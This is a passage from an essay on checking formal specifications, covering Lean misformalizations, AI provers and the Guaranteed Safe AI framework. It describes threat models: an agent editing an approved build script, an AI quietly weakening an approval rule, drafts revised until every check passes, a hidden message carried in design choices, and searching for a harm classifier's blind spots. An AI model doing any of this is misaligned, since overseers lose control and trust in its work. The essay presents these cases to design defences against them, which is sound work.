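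The first concerned a single requirement, which stated when a computer should mark every device on a communication line as failed so that their backups take over. The sentence joined about ten conditions with "and" and "or", and English has no rule for which of these words binds first. The phrase "within 100 millisec" could also apply to several different parts of the sentence.

Easterbrook and Callahan tried several times to turn the requirement into a table with a row for each condition and a column for each combination that triggers the action, but they still weren't sure they had it right. They then gave the English text to four people experienced with such tables, two of them experts. Each produced a different table, and the tables differed in how many conditions they listed and which combinations triggered the action.

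The researchers went through the differences one at a time and settled on a table with 11 conditions and four combinations. Easterbrook and Callahan point out that this table differed from all four individual attempts, so if it was correct, every attempt was wrong. Comparing separate translations had also revealed more disagreements than their earlier attempt to write one table together. The result shows that four experienced people can each produce a precise table without noticing that the sentence has several meanings. It doesn't show how often experts disagree, because it covers only one requirement, written in English that Easterbrook and Callahan call rather convoluted.

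In the second experiment, they combined the tables for six requirements and used a tool to check that every combination of failures had an action and that none had conflicting actions. This exposed another ambiguity. One requirement mentioned a switch "in the major (10-second) frame" and another a switch "in the last major frame". The researchers took these phrases to mean the same thing until the combined table became inconsistent. The first meant the current ten seconds, and the second meant the previous ten.

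The tool then reported that every pair of rows overlapped. The developers had started from a procedure that made its checks in a fixed order, but the English requirements omitted that order. The contractor's team had already reported this problem, and the developers issued a corrected draft before the researchers finished.

The reviewers' independence also made their work harder. They had trouble getting the developers' original models, and they had to redo the translation for every new draft. Easterbrook and Callahan were not confident that their tables matched the text they were checking, and any analysis of the tables would be worthless if they did not match. They concluded that translating the text had been more useful than the finished formal model.

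### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. Since nobody has a proof of an open problem, the maintainers can't test its statement by formalizing a known argument. They rely on several other checks:

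- **Human review.** People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution.
- **An outside audit.** Before the first release in May 2025, experts from outside the project examined the initial problems. One of them was Commelin, who had co-led the Liquid Tensor Experiment.
- **Test statements.** Contributors who add a definition should also prove simple facts about it. The collection has 2,144 test statements, and 98% of them have proofs.
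- **Attempted proofs and disproofs.** DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove each entry and to prove its opposite. People then inspect the results, which mostly turn out to reveal faulty statements.

AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove a statement because the two attempts reveal different faults. If it quickly disproves a famous conjecture, the formal version has probably lost a condition, and if it quickly proves one, the formal version is probably too weak.

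Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations so far:

| Source of the fault | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formalizer misread Lean's syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket put "equals infinity" inside a limit instead of after it |
| The formalizer overlooked how Lean represents something | 103 | A definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also counts the zeros beyond the highest power, so no polynomial qualified |
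| The formalizer misstated the English | 140 | The formal statement left out a condition |
| The English relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The problem concerned large numbers, but the formal statement covered all of them |
| The problem had changed as people repeated it | 15 | An early paper had "at most" where a later one had "equal to" |
| The original problem was mathematically wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728, discussed below |

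In 252 of these cases, or 87%, the English was clear and the formalizer made the mistake. Somebody had to question the source to find the other 39, which usually takes knowledge of the mathematics. Faults in the source may be more common than this count suggests, because they are harder to notice.

The number of fixes doesn't show how many faults remain. An audit of 100 randomly chosen statements gives a better idea. The auditors used an early frozen version of the collection and drew only on statements that were not open problems. They found 14 that did not match their sources:

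- Seven differed slightly from the source but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the original.
- Four were impossible to prove.
- Three were weaker than the source.

*Formal Conjectures* treats 14% as a lower bound. The project reviews its statements more thoroughly than most, so passing review doesn't guarantee that a statement is faithful. Many of the 100 statements were also simple tests, so the rate could be higher for difficult open problems.

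### Fixing the statement before the proof

When the same people write a formal statement and its proof, they may gradually change the statement into one they can prove. They can't do this if somebody else published the statement beforehand. In 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, and a solution to the Hopf problem, a question about the six-dimensional sphere. Formal Conjectures already contained formal statements of both problems, and formal proofs then confirmed the results using those statements.

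The most prominent case is the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth flow can break down. The official problem consists of four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would solve the problem. A and B state that smooth flows stay smooth, and C and D state that some break down.

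On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that a fluid flow can break down, with a written argument and a version in Lean. The proof establishes statements C and D of the Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem description, which cover breakdown in unbounded space and in the periodic case. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model took another 17 hours to formalize the result.

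*Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI used the repository's statement and changed only its imports, attributes, namespace and notation. A competitor runs the repository and had no reason to make OpenAI's proof easier. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not adapt the theorem to its proof, but the statement could still misrepresent the official problem.

A reviewer of the formal statement would have to check, for example, what it requires of the force and how it defines a solution. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains that OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and that a smooth external force drives it into a tightening vortex. If the formal statement did not require the force to be smooth, a prover could make the flow break down by applying a badly behaved force. C and D claim that no smooth solution exists, so they would be trivially true if the definition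 of a solution were so strict that nothing met it. A sanity lemma can exclude that extreme case by proving that a fluid at rest with no force on it counts as a solution.

Reviewers also need to check that the changes to notation did not alter the meaning. A person can compare the two texts, but identical text can have different meanings because Lean lets an author redefine symbols. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a tool called Comparator that checks for this. It compiles the trusted statement and the submitted proof separately, and accepts the proof only if the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to the trusted ones and the proof adds no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

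The first reactions to the proof were mixed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the problem solved but noted that the result was "not without controversy". International Business Times reported scepticism among mathematicians and said that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* also said that independent mathematicians still had to examine it.

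Part of the controversy concerned credit. OpenAI said it had started after hearing rumours about the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, whose work turned out to be on the related Euler equations. This dispute does not affect whether the formal statement matches the Clay Institute's wording.

### Deciding what Erdős meant

Paul Erdős posed hundreds of mathematical problems, often in a sentence or two. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and they account for almost half of the statements in Formal Conjectures. Erdős died in 1996, so formalizers who find an ambiguity can't ask him what he meant.

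The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Formal Conjectures statement of Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover made by Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. Some accounts say that Aristotle exploited a faulty statement. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that the statement contained an unintended extra condition but says that the proof did not use it.

Anyone can test the second account by deleting the condition and running Lean again. If Lean still accepts the proof, it also proves the statement without the condition, so the condition gave Aristotle no advantage. But this test checks only that condition. If the rest of the statement were easier than the problem Erdős had in mind, Lean would still accept the proof, and people would have to compare the statement with his papers to find out.

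In Problem 978, the attempt to formalize the question changed the question itself. The original asked whether a polynomial *f* of degree *k* has infinitely many values that are "(*k* − 2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power *k* − 2 divides them. For *k* = 5, these are the values that no prime cube divides. After several attempts at a formal version, the website added three conditions:

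- *k* is greater than 3. For *k* = 3, no prime at all could divide the value, so the value would have to be 1 or −1, and a polynomial takes these values only finitely often.
- *k* is not a power of two.
- No prime power *p*^(*k* − 2) divides every value of *f*. If 8 divided every value of a polynomial of degree 5, for example, the answer would obviously be no.

A mathematician reading the original would probably have assumed the first and third conditions without thinking, but the formalizers had to write them down because Lean doesn't add missing conditions.

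Problem 728 is more complicated, because people had to choose between possible questions. It concerns numbers *a*, *b* and *n* for which

```
a! * b!  divides  n! * (a + b - n)!
```

Here *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The problem asks how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be. As written, it has a trivial answer, because if *a* and *b* both equal *n*, the two sides are identical and the gap is *n*. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude cases like this, but the wording allows them.

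According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle on 4 January 2026. The proof was based on an argument from the language model GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one version of the problem, but nobody was sure that Erdős had intended this version. After a discussion, participants in the website's forum agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

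They also settled on the version they thought he had meant. In the theorem Sothanaphan describes, *a* and *b* must each be smaller than *n* by at least a fixed fraction, and the gap must lie between two multiples of the logarithm of *n*. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the intended version, and Aristotle had formally proved it by 6 January. The forum then accepted the problem as solved.

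Lean accepted both proofs, and people decided that only the second answered the question. They may have been wrong about what Erdős meant, but they wrote down their choice, so anyone who disagrees can see which theorem Aristotle proved. Sometimes people can't agree on a single version. For example, Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings in number theory. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and that a third version remains open.

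### Five readers with the same blind spot

If one reader often misses faults, a team might use five and go by the majority. Suppose that five programmers like Kaufman and Murali's, who each catch 49% of the wrong clauses, review the earlier specification with 100 clauses, and that their mistakes are independent. On average, they would flag:

| Who has to object | Wrong clauses flagged (of 5) | Right clauses flagged (of 95) |
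|---|---|---|
| One reader, working alone | 2.5 | 25 |
| At least three of the five | 2.4 | 11 |
| At least one of the five | 4.8 | 74 |

A majority vote of five readers catches a wrong clause 48% of the time, slightly less often than one reader. Voting makes a group more accurate only if each member is right more than half the time, and these readers catch a wrong clause less than half the time. Voting still reduces false alarms, because each reader usually accepts a correct clause.

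A team that investigates every objection catches 97% of the wrong clauses, but it also has to investigate 74 correct ones. That may be worth doing for a specification that protects something important. Checking would go faster if readers had to supply an example of the fault with each objection.

The 97% depends on the readers making independent mistakes. If half of the wrong clauses were obvious to everybody and nobody noticed the other half, each reader would still catch half, but five readers together would catch no more than one. The evidence suggests that some faults are much harder for everybody to notice. Only 10% of Kaufman and Murali's participants noticed the assertion that kept duplicates from the first list. At that rate, the chance that any of five readers would object to it is only 41%.

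In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. They had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but the programmers had trouble with the same difficult cases, so several versions failed on the same input far more often than independent mistakes would explain.

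The same could happen with separately written specifications. Easterbrook and Callahan's four people all disagreed, which revealed the ambiguity. If they had all misread the sentence in the same way, their tables would have matched and the researchers would have had no reason to look further. A team can reduce this risk by choosing people with different backgrounds and letting some of them consult the users or the existing system instead of the English text.

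### AI reviewers

An AI system can review every change at little cost. Reviewers for Formal Conjectures already use language models to compare formal statements with their sources, though a person still examines the discrepancies.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into Lean and uses a separate AI agent as the reviewer. One agent writes the theorems and an outline of the proofs. The reviewer then compares three versions of each main theorem: the one the researchers supplied, the outline's version in ordinary mathematical language, and the Lean statement. It checks whether the conditions, definitions and conclusions match. It can't edit anything, so it reports mismatches to a third agent, which repairs them. Other agents start on the proofs only when the reviewer has no more objections.

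The order matters because if a main theorem is misstated, all the work on its proof is wasted. The system proved all seven main theorems from two papers, along with hundreds of smaller results. This doesn't show that the reviewer was accurate, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

Other work suggests that AI reviewers miss a substantial share of faults. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 26% of its own faulty specifications, and Kaufman and Murali's programmers missed 51% of the wrong assertions. The tasks were different, so combining the two figures only illustrates how the benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether the two miss the same faults. If the model and a programmer made independent mistakes, about 13% of the faults would get past both. If the programmer missed everything that the model missed, 26% would get past both, and adding the programmer would not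 help.

A model that reviews its own work could miss many of the mistakes it made when writing it. Using a different model should help, but different models learn from much of the same text and may share some misreadings. No study discussed here measured how much different models' mistakes overlap.

An AI prover is a safer reviewer because Lean checks its work, so if AlphaProof disproves a statement, nobody has to trust its judgement. But a prover mainly exposes statements that are false or too easy. Seven of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures audit were still valid problems of at least the original difficulty, so attempting a proof would be unlikely to reveal them.

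An AI system can also translate the formal statement back into English, so that a domain expert who can't read Lean can compare it with the original. The translator should not see the original, or it may repeat what the author meant instead of what the formula means. Even then, the translation can hide a fault. In the competition problem about *t*² − 12*t* + 180 = 160, Lean's rule for subtraction made the intended answer, *t* = 2, wrong. A translator would probably write "*t* squared minus 12*t* plus 180 equals 160", which is what the author meant, so the expert would approve the faulty statement.

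The translation would be more useful if it included computed examples. An expert who read that the left side equals 180 when *t* = 2 would see that something was wrong.

LeanMarathon keeps an English version beside each theorem and automatically checks that the English and Lean proofs refer to the same earlier results. This keeps their structures aligned, but the two could cite the same results and still mean different things. *SaltBench* tests whether a model accurately explains its own Lean code, separately from whether readers understand the code. Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to turn Aristotle's proof of Problem 728 into ordinary mathematics, then checked everything by hand as carefully as he would check a paper of his own.

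### The file that changed

The engineer who wrote the approval rule now gives Version 5 to a reviewer who maintains the company's software. The reviewer knows little about formal logic but has spent years running build scripts, which are files of commands that assemble a program. One of the sensitive acts is "run build.sh", and the reviewer asks whether an approval still counts if somebody changes the file before the agent runs it.

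Suppose the owner reads build.sh, finds it harmless and approves it. The agent then edits the file, which needs no approval, and runs it. The log reads:

```
approve(person, run build.sh)
do(agent, run build.sh)
```

Version 5 accepts this log. The log would be identical if nobody had touched the file, so any rule that accepts the harmless case must also accept the dangerous one. The engineer can't fix this by changing the formula, and the earlier checks could not have found it, because they all worked on logs too.

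The engineer has to change what the log records. The name of an act should identify the contents of the file as well as the command. Software can compute a fingerprint of a file, a short code that in practice changes whenever the contents do. If the act includes the fingerprint, the same events look like this:

```
approve(person, run build.sh, fingerprint 7f3a)
do(agent, run build.sh, fingerprint c210)
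```

These are now two different acts. The second has a balance of 0, so the rule rejects it. The engineer also takes the opportunity to deal with suppliers who can log in and approve their own payments, by counting only the owner's approvals. The result is Version 6:

```
an act a is a command together with the fingerprint
of every file that the command runs

at the start:             balance(a) is 0 for every act a
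approve(owner, a):        balance(a) goes up by 1
approve(anyone else, a):  balance(a) stays the same
revoke(anyone, a):        balance(a) becomes 0
do(agent, a):             allowed only if balance(a) is at least 1;
                          balance(a) then goes down by 1
```

Version 6 depends on new assumptions about the software around it. The approval page must show the owner the same contents that the fingerprint describes. The control software must also take the fingerprint from the copy it is about to run, because otherwise the agent could swap the file after the fingerprint is taken.

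Many build scripts download other programs from the internet and run them. The owner can't approve the fingerprint of a file that a script will download tomorrow, since nobody knows yet what it will contain. The company can forbid such scripts, require them to name the exact version of everything they download, or accept that approving a script means trusting whatever it downloads.

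## Specifications of AI safety properties

Once an engineer has proved that the agent's control software obeys Version 6, the owner can rely on the software without reading it. The owner still has to understand Version 6 and its assumptions, which fit on a page. Some researchers want to take the same approach to AI systems that are too complex for anyone to understand. The AI system would produce its work together with a machine-checked proof, and people would only need to understand what the proof establishes.

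### Relying on the specification alone

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest version of this proposal, calling for computer hardware that runs powerful software only if it comes with a proof that it meets agreed standards. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that a simple program can check its proofs with little computation. Making such software involves finding the necessary algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They expect AI to take over most of this work, but they want humans to stay in control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

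*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) developed the idea into a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. The verifier can check each output before it has any effect, so nobody has to understand the AI system. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check the proof, so nobody has to follow that either.

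In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is the domain knowledge (W) and the safety specification is the requirement (R). People who rely on the proof therefore need to understand both.

The same arrangement could in principle cover alignment research. An AI system might propose a way to train its successors and attach a proof that any system trained that way has some property. People would then need to define the property formally, which is difficult for a property like sharing human values. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, excludes this use and describes the approach as safety engineering.

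Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each type would bring if it worked:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges rates the system by intuition |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks connecting some human concepts to the physical world |
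| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

Version 6 of the approval rule belongs on Level 3. The ranking assumes that each specification succeeds, so it doesn't reflect how easily anyone could check whether one does. A Level 7 specification would be the safest and the hardest to validate.

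### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple set up a programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to put these ideas into practice. The original 2024 plan was to show frontier AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

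ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that its Safeguarded AI programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems because general ones had improved so quickly. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is concentrating on cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027.

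Neither reason for the change is evidence that people can't specify safety. Ammann also recognises that automating the proofs makes the specification matter more, because trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds work on tools to help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and research on how groups with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification. These are goals, and the thesis reports no results on how well people audit with such tools.

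Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to supply a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. None of the works discussed here contains a safety case that formally states a safety property of a frontier AI model. ARIA's programme may produce assurance cases for the systems it funds, starting in cybersecurity.

### Three kinds of property

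Every check needs something from the property. Animation needs behaviour that a person can recognise as bad, tests need cases with known answers, sanity lemmas need consequences that people agree on, and review needs a short text. Safety properties differ widely in how much of this they supply:

| What the check needs | Rule over logged acts | Limit on a physical system | Contested concept |
|---|---|---|---|
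| Runs a person can recognise as bad | Yes, if the log records what matters | Yes, any reading above the limit | Only in clear cases |
| Labelled cases | Old logs and invented ones | Sensor records, with few accidents among them | Labels that reviewers dispute |
| Agreed consequences | Several | Many, from engineering | Few |
| A short text | About ten lines | One line, plus a model of the system | One line, plus a model of people |

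The approval rule is an example of the first kind. Dalrymple and colleagues list similar properties that they consider within reach, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the correct credentials, or that AI hardware works only in a certain place. Tegmark and Omohundro call the login property quite easy to write formally.

A specification may be easy to write, but the approval rule needed six versions. Tegmark and Omohundro also mention that for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock with that code could meet the login specification, because it opens only for people who enter the valid code. The specification would still be too weak, because people can know a valid code without being authorised to use it. An engineer who animated the specification could find this fault by having an outsider enter the right code,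 and could then add a rule about how people choose and protect codes.

### Limits on a physical system

Suppose an AI system controls a heater in a factory, and the liquid in the tank must never exceed 50 degrees. Anyone can recognise a violation. To prove that the controller prevents one, an engineer also needs a world model, such as this:

```
heater on for a minute:   the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees
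heater off for a minute:  the temperature does not rise
```

A controller that reads the temperature every minute and turns the heater on only at 48 degrees or below is safe in this model. The liquid can rise from 48 degrees to at most 50 before the next reading. Above 48, the heater is off and the temperature can't rise. The proof works for any starting temperature up to 50.

The model only limits how fast the temperature can rise, so it doesn't predict the temperature. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. A model that allows too much is safe but may be useless. If the model let the temperature rise by 60 degrees in a minute, the engineer could prove a controller safe only if the controller never turned the heater on above −10 degrees.

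Engineers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system more easily than the behaviour of its parts. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of recognising a pedestrian, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can still specify the safety of a self-driving car as a whole. They suggest a set of rules ranked by priority, and a smaller set for a backup system to follow when conditions fall outside the world model.

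### Contested concepts

Harm is much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, so the property needs a very detailed world model. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what an AI system believes. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether someone has been harmed.

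The usual checks still find some faults, such as a specification that allows advice to drink bleach, which is wrong on any view of harm. But when reviewers disagree about how to label a test case, a mismatch between the specification and one reviewer's label doesn't show whether the specification is wrong. Scores would mean little until the team chose whose judgement counts.

A Level 4 specification uses a neural network to recognise harm instead of defining it. The formal text might then be a single line, "no plan that the network classifies as harmful", whose meaning depends on the network's weights. Testing the network on typical cases gives little protection against an AI system that searches for exceptions. If the network wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a test on 1,000 harmful plans would find no mistakes about 90% of the time. But if the AI system considered a million harmful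 plans, the network would approve about 100 of them, and the system could choose whichever served its goal best. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, by which a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the framework is not promising for chatbots. It suggests specifying the conditions a system may not enter, which is narrower than defining everything people value. The resulting property may be precise enough to check, but someone still has to validate it as a substitute for what people value.

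For DNA synthesis machines, Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI system that verifies that each DNA sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

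The co-author replies that it would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without predicting the illness. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. This answers Dickson's claim that the task requires simulating a whole body, but it also changes the property. The new property is too weak, because Dickson mentions that someone could also cause harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into human cells, and such a sequence needs no protein to get in. The property is also too strong, because, as the co-author acknowledges, it would rule out some helpful gene therapies. The co-author offers the check as one layer of a larger defence, which would include stored antibodies, and says the check is beyond current capabilities.

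### Validating the model of the world

The limit on the tank takes one line to write, but a realistic model would have to cover the heater, the pipes, the sensors, the weather and the staff. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used property-based testing library, argues that a world model only moves the problem "around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

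Dickson gives the example of the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its onboard software, but the proof covered nothing else. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%. On this view, formal guarantees about AI in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods.

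Dickson also says that most supporters of the approach expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé objects in a comment that the framework doesn't rely on this, since a safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model can enter the guarantee. Suppose there is a proof that the system is safe in the model for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The chance that the system stays safe in reality is then at least

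```
(1 - ε)^n
```

For *ε* = 0.001, this is 99% after 10 steps, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. Dickson is therefore right that such guarantees weaken over time. The co-author replies that short guarantees are still useful if a new proof has to succeed before the system may continue. But somebody also has to justify the value of *ε*, and the proof doesn't help with that.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone. It shows less convincingly that people will understand what they are relying on, because that requires somebody to be able to read all the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.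 But such a model might exist only in the weights of a neural network, where no expert could audit it.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says that they "remain challenging to construct". Dalrymple and colleagues describe several ways to make a world model trustworthy. Experts could audit every part of it, or engineers could prove that it follows from the laws of physics. If the model is machine-learned, people could test whether it assigns enough credence to models from the scientific literature.

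The practices for checking specifications also apply to world models, but a world model is dangerous if it forbids something that can happen, whereas a safety specification is dangerous if it allows too much. Past records are therefore good test cases for a world model, which must allow everything that has already happened. If the factory's records show the liquid warming by 3 degrees in a minute, the heater model is wrong because it rules that out. A safety specification can't be tested this way, because only a person can really judge whether it is right. Past records don't cover situations that have never occurred, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create many of those.

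Engineers can also mutate the world model and rerun the proof, for example after changing the heater's limit from 2 degrees to 3. With a threshold of 48 degrees, the proof fails, so the guarantee depends on that limit and the engineers should measure it carefully. With a threshold of 45, the proof would succeed for any limit up to 5 degrees. A sanity lemma can also catch contradictions in the model. If the model required the heater to add at least 3 degrees and at most 2, no run could include the heater being on, and every controller that used it would pass vacuously.

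People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and require the system to be safe under all of them. This works for the approval rule, because a proof can allow the owner to press any button at any time, but not for manipulation. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, no message is provably safe, and ruling out some reactions requires a theory of how people respond. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

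The framework's defenders also propose monitoring software that would compare what actually happens with what the model allows and switch to a simpler backup controller if they differ. Monitoring is useful even with a proof, because the proof guarantees safety only if the model is right, and the monitor tests the model. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A monitor can't help if the first sign of an error is the accident itself. The backup also has to be safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous.

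Dickson's last objection is that even with a correct proof, buyers can't easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The co-author suggests cryptographic methods that tie the proof to a particular system, much as Version 6 ties an approval to a particular file. These methods assume that the hardware is trustworthy, which also has to be checked.

### Specifications written by an AI system

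World models and specifications on this scale would take people a long time to write, so the proposals rely on AI help. The co-author opposes fully automating the modelling, because the result could contain an AI system's mistakes or reflect its hidden aims. Instead, specialised AI tools would assist experts, and people could still audit everything.

AI could also shorten the audit. Lahiri describes ClassInvGen, a system that proposes class invariants, which are properties that a whole software module must always maintain. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for separate functions.

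But an AI system may produce a specification that passes the known checks and is still wrong. It doesn't need to intend this. If it keeps rewriting a draft until every check succeeds, the remaining faults will be ones that the checks can't detect. An AI system that wanted more freedom could do the same deliberately. Suppose a company asks one to tidy up Version 6, and it changes the line about the owner's approval:

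```
approve(owner, a):  balance(a) goes up by the number of files
                    that a runs, or by 1 if it runs none
```

The author could explain this as one approval for each file. Every act in the earlier test logs runs at most one file, so the new rule gives the same results on them. The earlier sanity lemmas also still hold, because the change affects only the owner's approvals. But if a script runs nine others, one approval now lets the agent run it ten times.

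If the colleague's independent definition were updated to count only the owner's approvals, an attempt to prove the new rule equivalent to it would fail and expose the change. Random testing against that definition would also expose the change, provided the generator produces acts that run several files. It might not produce them if the same AI system wrote both the rule and the generator. Other people, or at least a different AI system, should therefore write the tests and the second definition without seeing the draft. Many of the Codeforces tests for AI-written specifications came from such people.

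Reviewers can also withhold some checks from the author, but a withheld check becomes less useful each time they use it. Suppose each faulty draft has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the author submits 20 faulty drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Reviewers should limit the number of submissions and find out why a draft failed before they accept another.

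A company can also finalize the specification before an AI system starts on the software, just as mathematicians proved statements that were already in Formal Conjectures. It must finalize the world model too. Otherwise, in the heater example, an AI system could keep the limit of 50 degrees but change the model so that the heater adds at most 1 degree per minute. It could then prove that a controller may turn on the heater at 49 degrees, though the real liquid could reach 51.

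If a specification can't be changed, its faults remain, and the engineer found most of the approval rule's faults only after writing the first version. A company therefore needs a way to correct its specifications. Someone other than the system that writes the proof should approve each change, and the engineers should then repeat all the checks.

An untrusted AI system can exploit any choice that even a good specification leaves open. If the specification accepts 1,024 different designs for a component, the system's choice among them can carry a hidden 10-bit message. The co-author suggests requiring a proof that the accepted answer is the only one possible, so that the system can only give that answer or decline. This is what Silva and colleagues mean by a strong specification. Where this is impractical, the co-author would limit how much information the choice can carry. A safety rule such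 as Version 6 does neither, because it leaves the agent free to choose when to act.

### Predicting what a specification allows

People can approve a specification without knowing what it allows. The experiments on reading suggest this happens often, since people accepted many wrong specifications. Measuring such mistakes requires someone who knows whether the specification is right, and for a new safety property there may be no such person. It is easier to test whether readers can predict what the specification allows, because a tool can work out the correct answers from the specification. Greenman and colleagues detected misreadings of temporal logic this way, by asking questions about particular sequences.

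The same method could test whether people understand a safety specification before anyone relies on their approval. Someone other than the author would prepare a set of runs. The reader would study the specification, put away any tools that could work out the answers, and predict whether it allows each run. For Version 6, the questions might include these logs:

| Log | Version 6 | What a wrong prediction suggests |
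|---|---|---|
| approve(owner, *a*), approve(agent, *a*), do(agent, *a*), do(agent, *a*) | Rejects | The reader thinks the agent's approvals count |
| approve(owner, *a*), approve(owner, *a*), do(agent, *a*), do(agent, *a*) | Accepts | The reader thinks repeated approvals count once |
| approve(owner, *a*), approve(owner, *a*), revoke(owner, *a*), do(agent, *a*) | Rejects | The reader thinks a revocation cancels only one approval |
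| approve(owner, *a*), revoke(supplier, *a*), do(agent, *a*) | Rejects | The reader thinks only the owner can revoke |

After seeing the answers, the reader would judge whether each one is what the company wants. The last log might surprise the owner, because version 6 lets anyone revoke an approval, so a supplier could block a payment to a competitor. An owner who predicted the wrong answer would learn something about the rule and might change it.

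The choice of runs determines how much the test reveals. The specification should allow about half of them, and allowed and forbidden runs should be scored separately, because a reader who accepts everything would otherwise get half marks. Pairs of runs that differ in one event are useful if the specification allows only one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. A tool could do the same for a specification and a common misreading of it.

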